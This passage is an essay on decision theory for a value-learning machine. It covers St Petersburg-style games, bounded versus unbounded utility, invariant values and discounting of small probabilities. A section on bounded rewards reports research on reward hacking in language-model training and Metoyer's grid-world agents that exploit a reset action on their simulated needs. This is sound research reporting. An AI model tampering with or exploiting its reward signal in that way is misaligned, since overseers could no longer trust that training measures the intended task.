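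Three options, X, Y and Z, each have a half chance of paying 2, a quarter chance of paying 4, and so on. By stochastic equivalence, an agent should be indifferent between them. But however the coins land, Y and Z together pay exactly 2 more than two copies of X. The gain from exchanging X for Y plus the gain from exchanging X for Z is therefore always 2. If both differences have a fair price and prices add up, at least one of the prices must be positive. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that coherence rules out indifference between all options with the same distribution. With bounded utility, each difference would have an expectation of zero, so an example like this could not arise.

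In Meacham's simplified version of their argument, the contradiction needs three assumptions besides stochastic equivalence:

- An agent prefers a sure gain to nothing.
- If an agent is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between their difference and nothing.
- If an agent has no preference between a first option and a second, or between the second and a third, it has none between the first and the third.

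Meacham rejects the last premise, that lacking a preference is transitive. An agent may lack a preference because two options are equally good or because it can't compare them, and only equality has to be transitive. The difference between Y and X has infinite gains and losses, so we can't compare it with getting nothing. The same is true if we replace Y's consolation prize of 2 with 0, but the original difference is clearly better than the new one. The premise is therefore false here, and the argument fails.

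Meacham's positive argument is that only an option's probabilities and values seem able to affect whether choosing it is rational. If someone cares only about money, it doesn't matter which coin produces it. I find this persuasive, but Meacham's answer gives up the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Vallentyne and Lauwers agree with Seidenfeld and colleagues that options with the same distribution of values need not be equally good. A machine that followed them would have to track which state produces each payoff, even for actions with the same distribution.

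### Symmetries of value

*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell, 2025) keeps both stochastic equivalence and complete comparability. It adds two symmetry principles to fairly standard axioms: a complete and transitive ranking, independence, expected utility for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and stochastic dominance.

Under one symmetry principle, doubling every payoff in two lotteries, or adding 5 to every payoff in both, never changes which lottery is better. Under the other, changing the sign of every payoff in both lotteries reverses their ranking. These principles go beyond the familiar point that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. Changing these only relabels the same outcomes, whereas the symmetry principles compare one pair of lotteries with another pair that has different outcomes.

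They assign a value to a game that defeats most other methods. The alternating St Petersburg game pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its probability-weighted payoffs are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the running total never settles. But we can describe the game as a half chance of −2 and a half chance of playing the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. Suppose it is better than a sure −1/2. By the symmetry principles, the multiplied game is then worse than a sure 1. The whole game must therefore be worse than

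½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −1/2

which contradicts the supposition. Supposing it is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so its value is exactly −1/2.

To value the Pasadena game, Goodsell increases its losses slightly, so that the probability-weighted payoffs become 1 − 1 + ⅓ − ⅓ + ⅕ − ⅕ and so on. The extra losses have an expectation of ln 2, so this "Highland Park" game is worse than Pasadena by ln 2. Each gain in Highland Park has a matching loss that is twice as large and half as probable. If halving a chance exactly offsets doubling the stake, Highland Park is worth 0 and Pasadena is worth ln 2.

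This offsetting fails for the St Petersburg game, as the double-or-nothing example showed. Goodsell proves that it holds for the gains in Highland Park by adding a continuity axiom, under which small changes in expected difference cannot produce jumps in the ranking. With this axiom, the symmetry principles also imply a version of Colyvan's relative expectation theory. They also imply that the Arroyo game has a value of ln 2 and that the value of every symmetric lottery is its centre.

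This last result shows how Goodsell's ranking avoids the argument of Seidenfeld and colleagues. The difference between Y and X pays 2, 4, 8 and so on if the second coin lands heads, and 0, −2, −6 and so on if it lands tails. These payoffs are symmetric around 1, so the difference, taken as a gamble, is worth 1. But Y and X have the same distribution and are equally good, so Goodsell must reject the assumption that anyone indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between their difference and nothing. Someone drawn to relative expectation may find this hard to accept, because the point of that theory was to compare options by their differences.

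Goodsell proves that the symmetry principles are consistent with the other axioms, but the proof doesn't provide a usable ranking. It starts from a partial ranking, shows that we can always extend it, and uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to conclude that a complete ranking exists. At some steps, we could declare a lottery good, bad or neutral without contradiction. So although the axioms require every pair of options to be ranked, they don't determine every comparison. As Goodsell notes, Lauwers has shown that completeness is unacceptable from a constructivist point of view, given the other assumptions. A programmer could implement particular results, such as the value of −1/2, but could not write down the whole ranking.

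### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* starts from the weaker requirement that an agent must not choose a stochastically dominated option. The agent may otherwise choose as it likes. This requirement applies even when expectations don't exist.

On its own, the principle looks far too weak. A bet that wins 30 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1 has an expectation of 2.1, but it doesn't dominate declining, because it has a lower chance of reaching a value of at least 0. Tarsney points out that an agent concerned with the total value in the world is also uncertain about everything the choice doesn't affect. The agent should therefore compare options by their payoff plus this background value, and adding the background can make a bet with a higher expectation dominate.

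Suppose the background value is independent of the bet and has density proportional to e^(−|v|/100), so that it is typically about 100 in one direction or the other. For any level *t*, winning the bet brings the total above *t* if the background is up to 30 below it, while losing the bet brings the total down to *t* or lower if the background is up to 1 above it. The comparison is least favourable to the bet when *t* is very low. There, as multiples of the chance that the background is below *t*, the bet raises the chance of exceeding *t* by

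0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.026

and lowers it by

0.9 × (e^(0.01) − 1) ≈ 0.009

The bet therefore raises the chance of exceeding every level, and an agent with this background uncertainty must accept it.

The result requires the background's tails to shrink no faster than exponentially and its distribution to be wide compared with what is at stake. With a Gaussian background, however wide, losing 1 multiplies the chance of falling below *t* by a factor that grows without limit as *t* falls. A 10% chance of winning cannot make up for that, so the bet never dominates. The bet also doesn't dominate with an exponential background of typical size 1 instead of 100.

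Tarsney's approach also limits fanaticism. In the example with the wide exponential background, the first figure can't exceed the probability of winning, however large the prize. So if that probability is below about 1%, the bet doesn't dominate declining, and the agent may accept or decline it.

The book-shelving machine could use this approach. Without background uncertainty, neither asking nor shelving at once dominates, because shelving is more likely to yield a value of 1 and asking is less likely to yield 0.2 or less. Asking dominates if we add an independent background with exponential tails and a typical size of 1 under the two ordinary hypotheses. The Pasadena hypothesis makes no difference as long as it gives both actions the same distribution, even if the daughter's coin would land differently depending on the action.

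However, the method requires value to be unbounded in both directions, since a bounded background has no exponential tails. It also cannot rank two options when one makes an extremely uncertain future more likely. If that future could be extremely good or extremely bad, the option raises the probability of both extremes, so neither option dominates.

### Choices that affect the far future

Wilkinson thinks a decision theory has to deal with such choices. *The unexpected value of the future*, published in the journal *Ergo* in February 2026, uses the Aquila game to represent the value of the far future and examines which extensions of expected value theory can handle five kinds of choice. In the skewed version of the game, good futures are more probable than equally extreme bad ones, or the reverse.

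| Choice | Relative expectation, matched by rank | Weak expectation of each option | Invariant value, applied to differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals, with the same prospects for the future | equal | no verdict | equal |
| Saving a life now, with the future's prospects unchanged | better | no verdict | better |
| Making good futures more likely relative to bad ones | better | no verdict | better |
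| Making human survival more likely | no verdict | no verdict | depends on the skew |
| Several of these effects at once | no verdict | no verdict | depends on the details |

Invariant value theory is Wilkinson's extension, which also appears in the earlier paper *Flummoxing Expectations*. We leave out an option's best and worst results, with the same small probability ε at each end, and add up the probability-weighted values of the rest. The option's invariant value is the limit of this sum as ε shrinks to zero. Principal values instead cut off gains and losses at the same size. For difficult comparisons, Wilkinson first matches the two options by rank, as Meacham does, and then applies the invariant-value procedure to the differences.

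Invariant values agree with ordinary and weak expectations wherever those exist. The symmetric Aquila game has an invariant value of 0, so changing the probability of survival makes no difference if good and bad futures are exactly balanced. Raising that probability is better if good futures are more probable and worse if bad ones are.

Wilkinson argues that we should remove equal probabilities from both ends, rather than, say, twice as much from the top as from the bottom, because only equal removal always gives a symmetric lottery a value at its centre. This is a reasonable defence for someone who already wants symmetric gains and losses to cancel.

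A more serious objection is that the theory violates independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two options doesn't change which is better. The symmetric Cauchy lottery has an invariant value of 0. Let C be the same lottery with every loss replaced by 0. By independence, a 50% chance of the Cauchy lottery and a 50% chance of C should be exactly as good as a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of C. But C adds only to the upper tail, so removing equal probabilities from both ends no longer removes gains and losses of equal size. The first mixture comes out better by (ln 2)/π, about 0.22.

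For a value learner, this means that a hypothesis under which two actions are equally good can reverse their ranking. Suppose the machine has two equally probable hypotheses. Under one, the first action produces the Cauchy lottery and the second produces a sure 0.1. Under the other, both actions produce C. The second action is better under one hypothesis and no worse under the other, but the first action's overall invariant value is higher by 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17. Goodsell's ranking, which satisfies independence, favours the second action. Wilkinson replies that any theory satisfying independence must violate one of several other plausible conditions, so violating independence may be acceptable. But relative expectation was attractive for a value learner because it ignores hypotheses under which the available actions are equally good.

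The theory also has a fanatical consequence. In the skewed Aquila game, the gains that remain after the cut are roughly proportional to a₁²/ε and the losses to a₂²/ε, where a₁ and a₂ set the probabilities of good and bad extremes. If a₁ is even slightly larger than a₂, the invariant value is infinite. Wilkinson points out that any increase in the probability of a good future, however slight, is then better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Meacham's theory and principal values have the same implication, and Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory does too.

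Wilkinson also acknowledges that a realistic mixture of models might produce a distribution that even invariant values can't handle. A general prior over computable environments is likely to cause trouble. If utility is computable and unbounded above, de Blanc's construction makes the cut-off for the best results outgrow every computable function of 1/ε. A machine with that prior therefore couldn't compute the cut-off, even if the limit existed.

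## Bounding the utility function

Comparing actions by their differences leaves some pairs unranked, and most versions of the method fail under a prior over all computable environments. Bounding utility is simpler because it gives every action a finite expected utility, and Savage's axioms already require a bound. But a value learner can apply the bound in several places, some of which don't solve the problem, and any bound tight enough to matter changes which gambles the agent accepts.

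### Three places for the bound

Designers can restrict the learner to bounded hypotheses. They can instead allow unbounded hypotheses and squash each one separately, by passing its values through a strictly increasing function that levels off towards an upper and a lower limit. Or they can put the values of all the hypotheses on a common scale and squash them with a single function.

The first two methods give each hypothesis its own limits, which may have no common bound. The average can then fail as it did for theories T and R, whose amplifications were all bounded. Suppose hypothesis Uᵢ has weight wᵢ and its values never exceed Bᵢ in size. Its terms in the value learner's sum then add up to at most wᵢBᵢ, even if we ignore their signs. The sum therefore exists for every action if

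w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + w₃B₃ + …

is finite, or in other words if the average limit is finite. Learning preserves this condition, because evidence that had probability *q* beforehand can raise a weight by a factor of at most 1/*q*. But the condition still depends on the initial weights, whereas with a common limit B, the sum can't exceed B whatever the weights are.

The third method also has to squash values at the right stage. Some moral theories value an option by its expected value. If the option is a Pasadena game, there is no such number to squash. Averaging over the hypotheses within each history and then squashing the result has a similar gap, since that average may not exist either. The safe order is to squash the value of each history under each hypothesis before averaging anything:

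V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × f(U(h))

where *f* is the squashing function.

### Squashing on a common scale

Baker tests the third method with the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Replacing each utility u with 100 tanh(u/100) hardly changes small values, so 10 becomes 9.97, while 1,000,000 becomes almost exactly 100. In Baker's first example, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

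| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| Option A, squashed | 9.97 | 5.00 | 9.97 |
| Option B, squashed | 5.00 | 100 | 5.00 |

The fanatical theory leads the agent to choose B without squashing, but with squashing the agent prefers A by a comfortable margin. In the second example, the agent has a credence of 0.49 in one theory and 0.51 in another, and the stakes are high under both.

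| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 |
| Option B | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 |
| Option A, squashed | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| Option B, squashed | 0 | 100 | 51 |

Intuitively, the agent should choose A, since the theories are about equally credible and ten times as much is at stake under the first. Squashing makes the stakes look equal, so the agent instead follows the second theory, which it considers slightly more credible.

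Baker concedes that a different function would reverse this verdict. Replacing both 100s in the formula with any constant C between about 5,100 and 520,000 gives the intuitive answer in both examples. But with C at 100,000, the function still can't distinguish stakes of one million from stakes of ten million. And if the credence in the fanatical theory rises to one in 10,000, that theory again determines the answer in the first example.

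A hypothesis with credence *p* can change the difference between two actions by at most 2*p*C. If C is 100, a credence of 0.00001 can shift the comparison by at most 0.002, but if C is 10⁵⁰, a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ can shift it by 20 billion. A bound that high still guarantees a defined expectation, but it does almost nothing to prevent fanatical choices.

### What squashing does to gambles

Squashing keeps the order of guaranteed outcomes under each hypothesis but can reverse preferences between lotteries. Suppose a pipe bursts above the bookshelves. The book-shelving machine can save 100 books for certain, or try something that saves 300 books half the time and none otherwise. If each book is worth 1, the gamble has an expected value of 150 and the safe option 100. Under Baker's function, the gamble is worth about 50 and the safe option about 76, so the machine chooses the safe option. It does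 so even if every hypothesis it holds assigns the same value to each book, which makes the gamble better under all of them before squashing.

Losses have the opposite effect. A certain loss of 100 books has a utility of about −76, while a 50% chance of losing 300 has a utility of about −50. The machine would choose the gamble, although the gamble loses 150 books on average. Beckstead and Thomas find such risk-seeking about very bad outcomes especially implausible.

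They also show how extreme the caution about good outcomes can be. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone's utility very close to its upper limit, and a fair coin will decide between those years and an hour of misery. The person is then offered 10⁸⁰ happy years instead of 10¹⁰ if the misery would last one second longer. A bounded agent may refuse, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away.

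Squashing also makes the choice of zero matter. In an earlier example, one hypothesis counted all the happiness there has ever been and another counted only happiness from now on, and the two always led to the same choices. After squashing, they no longer always do. If past happiness comes to 1,000 and an action adds 10 more, the action raises the value of Baker's function by 9.97 under the second hypothesis but by less than a ten-millionth under the first.

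Beckstead and Thomas use this dependence on unaffected parts of the world to construct a stranger case. Suppose utility is Baker's bounded function applied to the number of good lives. With probability *p*, a distant galaxy that nobody here can influence contains 2,000 such lives; otherwise it is empty. One project would create 2,000 lives here, with a probability of only *p* divided by a trillion, and only if the galaxy is empty. Another would create a trillion times as many, but only if the galaxy is inhabited. The first project adds *p* × 10⁻¹⁰ to expected utility. The second adds less than *p* × 10⁻¹⁵, because when it succeeds, the distant lives already bring utility close to its upper bound.

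A bound can even encourage bets on remote possibilities. In another of their examples, the citizens of a utopia have good evidence that their history was as happy as their present, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They can choose either an action that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true, or one that benefits a few people if the records are false. If the records are true, the world's utility is already close to the upper limit, so the benefits to everyone add little. An agent with a bounded utility function may therefore choose to help the few people in the unlikely case.

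Someone whose values level off might accept all of these choices. But the choices are errors in a value learner if its designers imposed a limit that isn't in the values of the people it serves.

### Whether people's values are bounded

Cramer's answer to the St Petersburg puzzle already included an upper limit on the value of a prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million. If we cap the value of a prize at 2²⁴, or about 17 million, the first 24 tosses contribute 24 to the game's expectation and all the later ones together contribute 1, for a total of 25.

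Sprenger and Heesen say most people would pay no more than $25 to play the St. Petersburg game. They defend bounded utility as psychologically realistic, since there is no practical difference between having $10⁵⁰ and $10¹⁰⁰. Under a bound, more money can still always add some utility, but the additions eventually become negligible. Sprenger and Heesen also cite Aumann's objection to staking a long and happy life on a minute chance of something better. *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* lists Karl Menger and Paul Samuelson among those who required utility to be bounded.

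Sprenger and Heesen consider two objections to bounding utility. The first is that a bound trivialises the puzzles by turning every game into an ordinary one. They reply that they doubt we can speak consistently about rational choice in such games if utility is unbounded. The second is that a bound makes the price of a game depend on each person's utility function. This is hardly a drawback for a value learner, whose purpose is to find out what particular people value.

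The evidence about money only weakly supports a general bound, because it may only show that we run out of useful things to buy. Aumann's argument extends beyond money. He noted, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a prize could be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery or doing research with possibly spectacular results. But his argument still concerns what someone would risk for their own benefit. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that even extra years of one's own happy life have bounded value, and find a bound less plausible for other goods. For example, a further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad because many others preceded it. Baker agrees with Bradley Monton that we can always imagine more "sweet little orphans" who could benefit from a decision, each of whom matters as much as those already counted.

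One might still argue that moral theories specify which utility functions to adopt, and that rational utility functions are bounded, so every credible moral theory has a bounded utility function. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each additional happy day equally and to be neutral about risk, which implies an unbounded utility function. This doesn't settle the matter, but it makes certainty that utility is bounded hard to justify.

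The essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* appeals to introspection instead. Its author tries to imagine better and better utopias and finds that they approach an optimum. If the author cared only about the number of paper clips, by contrast, each additional one would improve the world by the same amount. A reader asks where the limit lies. If it is low enough to affect practical decisions, it looks like insensitivity to scale, and if it is astronomically high, it makes no practical difference. The author puts it somewhat above their best hopes for humanity's future. That may be accurate for the author's own values, but it doesn't give designers a bound to use for anyone else.

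### Uncertainty about the bound

Designers who don't know the limit could let the machine learn it. Suppose the owner would choose a 50% chance of saving 300 books over saving 100 for certain. Under the function C × tanh(x/C), the gamble is better only if C is above about 208. Accepting gambles with larger stakes would raise this minimum. But an owner who values every book equally will accept every gamble with a higher expected number of books saved, so the machine will never find an upper limit for C. The upper tail of its prior therefore keeps its shape, as it does for extreme rewards in the Bradley-Terry model.

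An average of bounded functions with different limits can be unbounded. Suppose the limit C is 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The average of C × tanh(*x*/C) over these possibilities is about 10.6 when *x* is 1,000 and 20.6 when *x* is a million. Each doubling of a large *x* adds almost exactly 1, so the machine's overall utility grows without limit, like a logarithm. A St Petersburg game whose prizes grow fast enough, such as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, then has an infinite expected utility.

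In general, the averaged function has an upper limit if and only if the mean of C is finite, and the limit equals that mean. The averaged function can therefore be unbounded even when it is certain that *some* bound exists. To prevent this, the designers have to choose a prior that makes very high bounds improbable enough to keep the mean finite, or fix a largest bound in advance.

Baker raises a similar problem about whether to squash at all. An agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how cautious to be about moral value. In Baker's first example, options A and B are worth 10 and 15 to an agent that maximises the plain average, and 9.97 and 5 to one that squashes first. If the agent weights these figures by its credence in each rule, it prefers B once its credence in the plain average exceeds about one half. If the fanatical theory's stakes rise from a million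 to a trillion, the plain average for B becomes about 10 million, and the agent prefers B with a credence of only one in two million in that rule. With infinite stakes, any positive credence is enough.

Baker doesn't claim that the agent should average in this way, since there is no accepted theory for handling uncertainty about decision rules. One might escape the problem by denying that any rules govern this kind of uncertainty. Designers could program the machine to squash, so that it would have no uncertainty about decision rules. But if they chose the wrong bound, the machine could not learn this from people's choices.

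### Bounded rewards in practice

Developers of reinforcement learning systems often limit rewards, though usually to make training more stable. DeepMind's 2013 Atari agents treated every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This let the same training settings work for games with very different scoring systems, but the agents could not distinguish large gains from small ones.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rewards used to train language models should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the model's response and applies the logistic function to the difference. The result is the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability that the model's response is preferred to the reference. Once a response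 scores well above the reference, this probability is close to 1, so the model gains little from a higher score.

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with different versions of the same reward. A second language model then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those from before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

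| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Logarithm of a logistic function, bounded only from above | 47.56% |
| Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| PAR | 70.81% |

The two methods with fixed limits of 0 and 1 did best. Clipping also limits the reward at any given moment, but its limits move with the scores. A model that keeps raising its scores therefore also raises the upper limit, which may be why clipping failed.

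PAR's benefits were smaller and less clear for the model Qwen3-4B-Base and for a training algorithm that doesn't use a separate network to predict future rewards. Fu and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from making such a network's predictions more stable. They also report that PAR did little to improve a model's best performance during training. Its main advantage was keeping performance high for longer, which made it less important to stop training at the right time.

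Other developers have changed the shape of a bounded reward. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026) trains language models on problems with many constraints and sums a separate bounded reward for each, so that one large error can't obscure progress on the others. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) magnifies differences near the top of the scale, where squashing would shrink them. It trains a critic, a model that comments on another model's work, and rewards it for the resulting improvement. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, raising a score from 0.9 to 0.95 earns about twelve times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.15. The stated reason is that equal rewards would discourage the critic from finding subtle flaws in work that is already good.

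A bound also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple grid world. The agents earned a reward for finishing, plus up to 0.75 per attempt for relieving simulated needs. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs when they couldn't tamper with these needs, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an action that reset the needs directly.

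Giving up on the task did not maximise the agents' total reward, since on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a way to reach the goal that earned more than any failed attempt could. The best strategies Metoyer found with tampering used the reset once or twice and still completed the task. The learning algorithm failed to find such strategies, and its agents' behaviour stayed close to random. In a further test, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored learning in every run.

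## Cutting off extreme outcomes and improbable hypotheses

A bound on utility changes what every large outcome is worth. Designers who don't want that can keep the utility functions as they are and leave some terms out of the value learner's sum. They could have the machine:

- limit the payoffs, by ignoring outcomes beyond a certain size or counting them as if they were exactly that size
- ignore improbable outcomes, whatever their utility
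- ignore improbable utility hypotheses and average over the rest
- spread all its probability over finitely many outcomes

For a value learner, an outcome here means a history paired with a hypothesis. Ignoring improbable hypotheses doesn't guarantee that the average exists, because a Pasadena hypothesis with a weight above the threshold still makes it undefined. Each of the other procedures gives a finite number if every utility is finite, but that number can depend on choices unrelated to what the owner values.

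### Where to make the cut

An agent that counts only the first *n* results of the St Petersburg game values the game at *n*, and the largest payoff it counts is 2ⁿ. If the agent can take a sure payoff of 20 instead of playing, its choice depends on the cutoff. It takes the sure payoff if it ignores payoffs above 600,000, because it then counts 19 results, but it plays if it ignores only payoffs above three million, because it then counts 21.

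Ignoring payoffs above, say, three million also makes a prize of four million worth less than a prize of two million. Counting the larger prize as three million avoids this, but it amounts to bounding the utility function.

The idea of ignoring improbable outcomes is as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the game, suggested counting very improbable cases as nothing. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) reports the thresholds chosen by the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and by the philosopher Bradley Monton in 2019. The last column shows what the St Petersburg game is worth under each threshold.

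| | Threshold | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | 13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day | 17 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Fifty tails in a row | 50 |

An agent with Monton's threshold would give up the sure 20 to play, but an agent with either of the other thresholds would not. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. That may be acceptable for a gambler, but Kosonen doubts it works in ethics, where the question is which option is better. A value learner's designers would also be choosing the threshold for someone else.

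A probability threshold is attractive because it lets an agent refuse Pascal's mugger and still hold that every additional life matters as much as the last. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) also treats fanaticism as extremely counterintuitive. Nicholas Smith, who considers discounting small probabilities permissible but not required, argues that it gives the Pasadena game a reasonable price. The price differs little between Buffon's threshold (0.73) and Monton's (0.68), but Sprenger and Heesen showed that ignoring other sets of improbable results gives other prices.

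With a prior over all computable environments, the threshold matters far more. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a threshold of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ lets in the 88-bit expression for a googolplex, which contributes a googolplex divided by 2⁸⁸. Lowering the threshold to 2⁻¹²⁰ lets in an expression for a 1 followed by a googolplex of zeros, which makes the previous total negligible. (A complete environment needs some further code, so the real thresholds would be lower.)

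### How many hypotheses there are

Whether a credence threshold excludes a hypothesis depends on how finely the designers divide it. Suppose the book-shelving machine ignores every utility hypothesis with a credence below 10⁻⁶. It considers a hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻⁵, but if the designers list that hypothesis as 100 equally probable variants that differ in some trivial detail, each has a credence of 10⁻⁷ and the machine ignores them all.

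This can reverse a choice. In the earlier example, theory T favoured action A, theory R favoured action B, and the machine also considered amplifications of both by 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose that T's family has 55% of the credence and R's has 45%, divided among the amplifications as before. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the machine keeps 19 amplifications of T, each adding 0.55 to A's lead, and 18 of R, each subtracting 0.45, so A wins by 2.35. If every amplification of T is split equally into 100 near-copies, only those of the 12 smallest sizes stay above the threshold, and B wins by 1.5, even though T's family still has 55% of the credence.

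Kosonen discusses the same problem for outcomes. The most natural solution is to treat outcomes with the same utility as one outcome, but this doesn't help if a dart can land anywhere on a board and every point has a different utility, because each outcome then has probability zero. A learner that is unsure of a continuous quantity, such as the weight its owner gives to red spines, is in the same position. Its designers could group the possible weights into ranges, but whether a range is cut off would depend on how wide they made it.

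Deleting a hypothesis is also different from ignoring it when choosing. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, argue that assuming such theories can safely be left out can seriously distort applications of Bayes' theorem to the history of science. Suppose a hypothesis has a credence of 10⁻⁷ and the machine then receives evidence a billion times more probable under it than under its rivals. The credence should rise to about 99%, but it stays at zero if the machine has deleted the hypothesis.

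A machine that keeps updating the hypotheses it ignores can recover from this, but it has little reason to look for the evidence it would need. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists several drawbacks of excluding improbable states. One is that the agent won't accept any bet on an excluded state. For the same reason, a value learner wouldn't spend even a second on a question that could matter only if an ignored hypothesis were true.

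### Dominated choices and cycles

The simplest way to ignore improbable outcomes is to drop those below a probability threshold and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A free ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars is then worth the same as no ticket. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves this case, but Kosonen shows that the rule can still rank one option above another when the first is never better and sometimes worse.

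| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The chance of winning $100 is below the threshold for both options, so the agent ignores that prize. Option A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × $10 = $5.05, and option B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5. The agent prefers A because B's extra $90 turns a $10 prize it would have counted into a $100 prize it ignores.

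Monton proposes adding a separate requirement to respect dominance. He also argues that violations shouldn't count against discounting, because expected utility theory violates dominance too when a possible state has probability zero. The comparison is not very reassuring, because although expected utility theory can ignore an improvement in a state of probability zero, it doesn't rank the worse option higher.

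Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes gives the right answer in the table but can produce a cycle. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 0.02.

- Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

The agent compares two options at a time and groups the numbers that give the same pair of payoffs. A beats B because the 2% chance of $1,000 just meets the threshold and is worth $20. B beats C because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is too small to count. C beats A because the two options pay the same on a 1 but not on a 2, so these numbers are separate states with a probability of 1% each. The agent ignores both, and on every other number C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

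Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the problem is general. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which an agent should ignore, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for recognising these lotteries. According to Cibinel, any such procedure leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those of the orthodox theory or to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid the dilemma.

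Even a fixed threshold still allows some fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, an agent whose threshold is just below one in 2 quadrillion will still give up any sure payoff for a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of something sufficiently better. A vague threshold would soften this, but a program needs a definite one.

### Paying to keep a gamble

Tail discounting avoids the dominated choice in the table. The agent orders an option's results from worst to best, ignores a fixed probability at each end, and averages the rest. Wilkinson's invariant values begin the same way, but the ignored probability shrinks to zero.

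Ignoring extreme outcomes violates independence. Kosonen uses this violation to build a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have had for free. Suppose the agent ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes, measured by probability. It holds a lottery that pays $1 with probability 98% and otherwise leads to a second gamble, with equal chances of winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. If it reaches the second gamble, it will be able to swap it for a certain payoff of $0.

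The overall chance of losing the million is 1%, so the agent ignores it and values the lottery without the swap at $1. With the swap, the lottery pays $1 with probability 98% and otherwise nothing, and the agent values it at about $0.99. But if the agent reaches the second gamble, the chance of losing the million is 50%, so the agent will certainly swap. Foreseeing this, it pays half a cent at the start to make the swap impossible. It could have kept the same lottery for free by declining the swap later.

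The agent could instead resolve in advance not to swap, and stick to it. Kosonen finds this untenable, since it means choosing an even chance of losing a million dollars over losing nothing, and the example works however large the loss is. Kosonen acknowledges in a note that some would call a similar objection question-begging, because it amounts to rejecting the agent's original preference. Agents with unbounded utility are also open to money pumps, as Lin's journey showed, but Lin's pump needed infinitely many possible prizes, while this one needs only three.

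A threshold can also give a value learner a reason to avoid asking questions, because an answer could raise an ignored hypothesis above the threshold and change what the learner does.

### Small risks that add up

In a 2016 article, Yoaav Isaacs objected that discounting treats some terrible gambles as safe. Baker's example is a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of a penny. If the chance of doom is one in a million, an agent that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 accepts the lottery. If it accepts a million times, it has a 63% chance of causing doom, in return for at most $10,000.

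Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar suggestion about seatbelts. The risk of dying on a single 500-mile drive may be negligible, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so it makes sense to adopt a policy of wearing a seatbelt. This answer works well for seatbelts, but it requires the agent to decide which choices belong together, and a machine's designers would have to specify that in advance. Kosonen adds that the reply isn't available in the money pump.

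The risks can also be spread over many people. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys it, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but somebody will probably be hit. If we consider only each person's prospects and ignore negligible risks, the shot is better for everyone.

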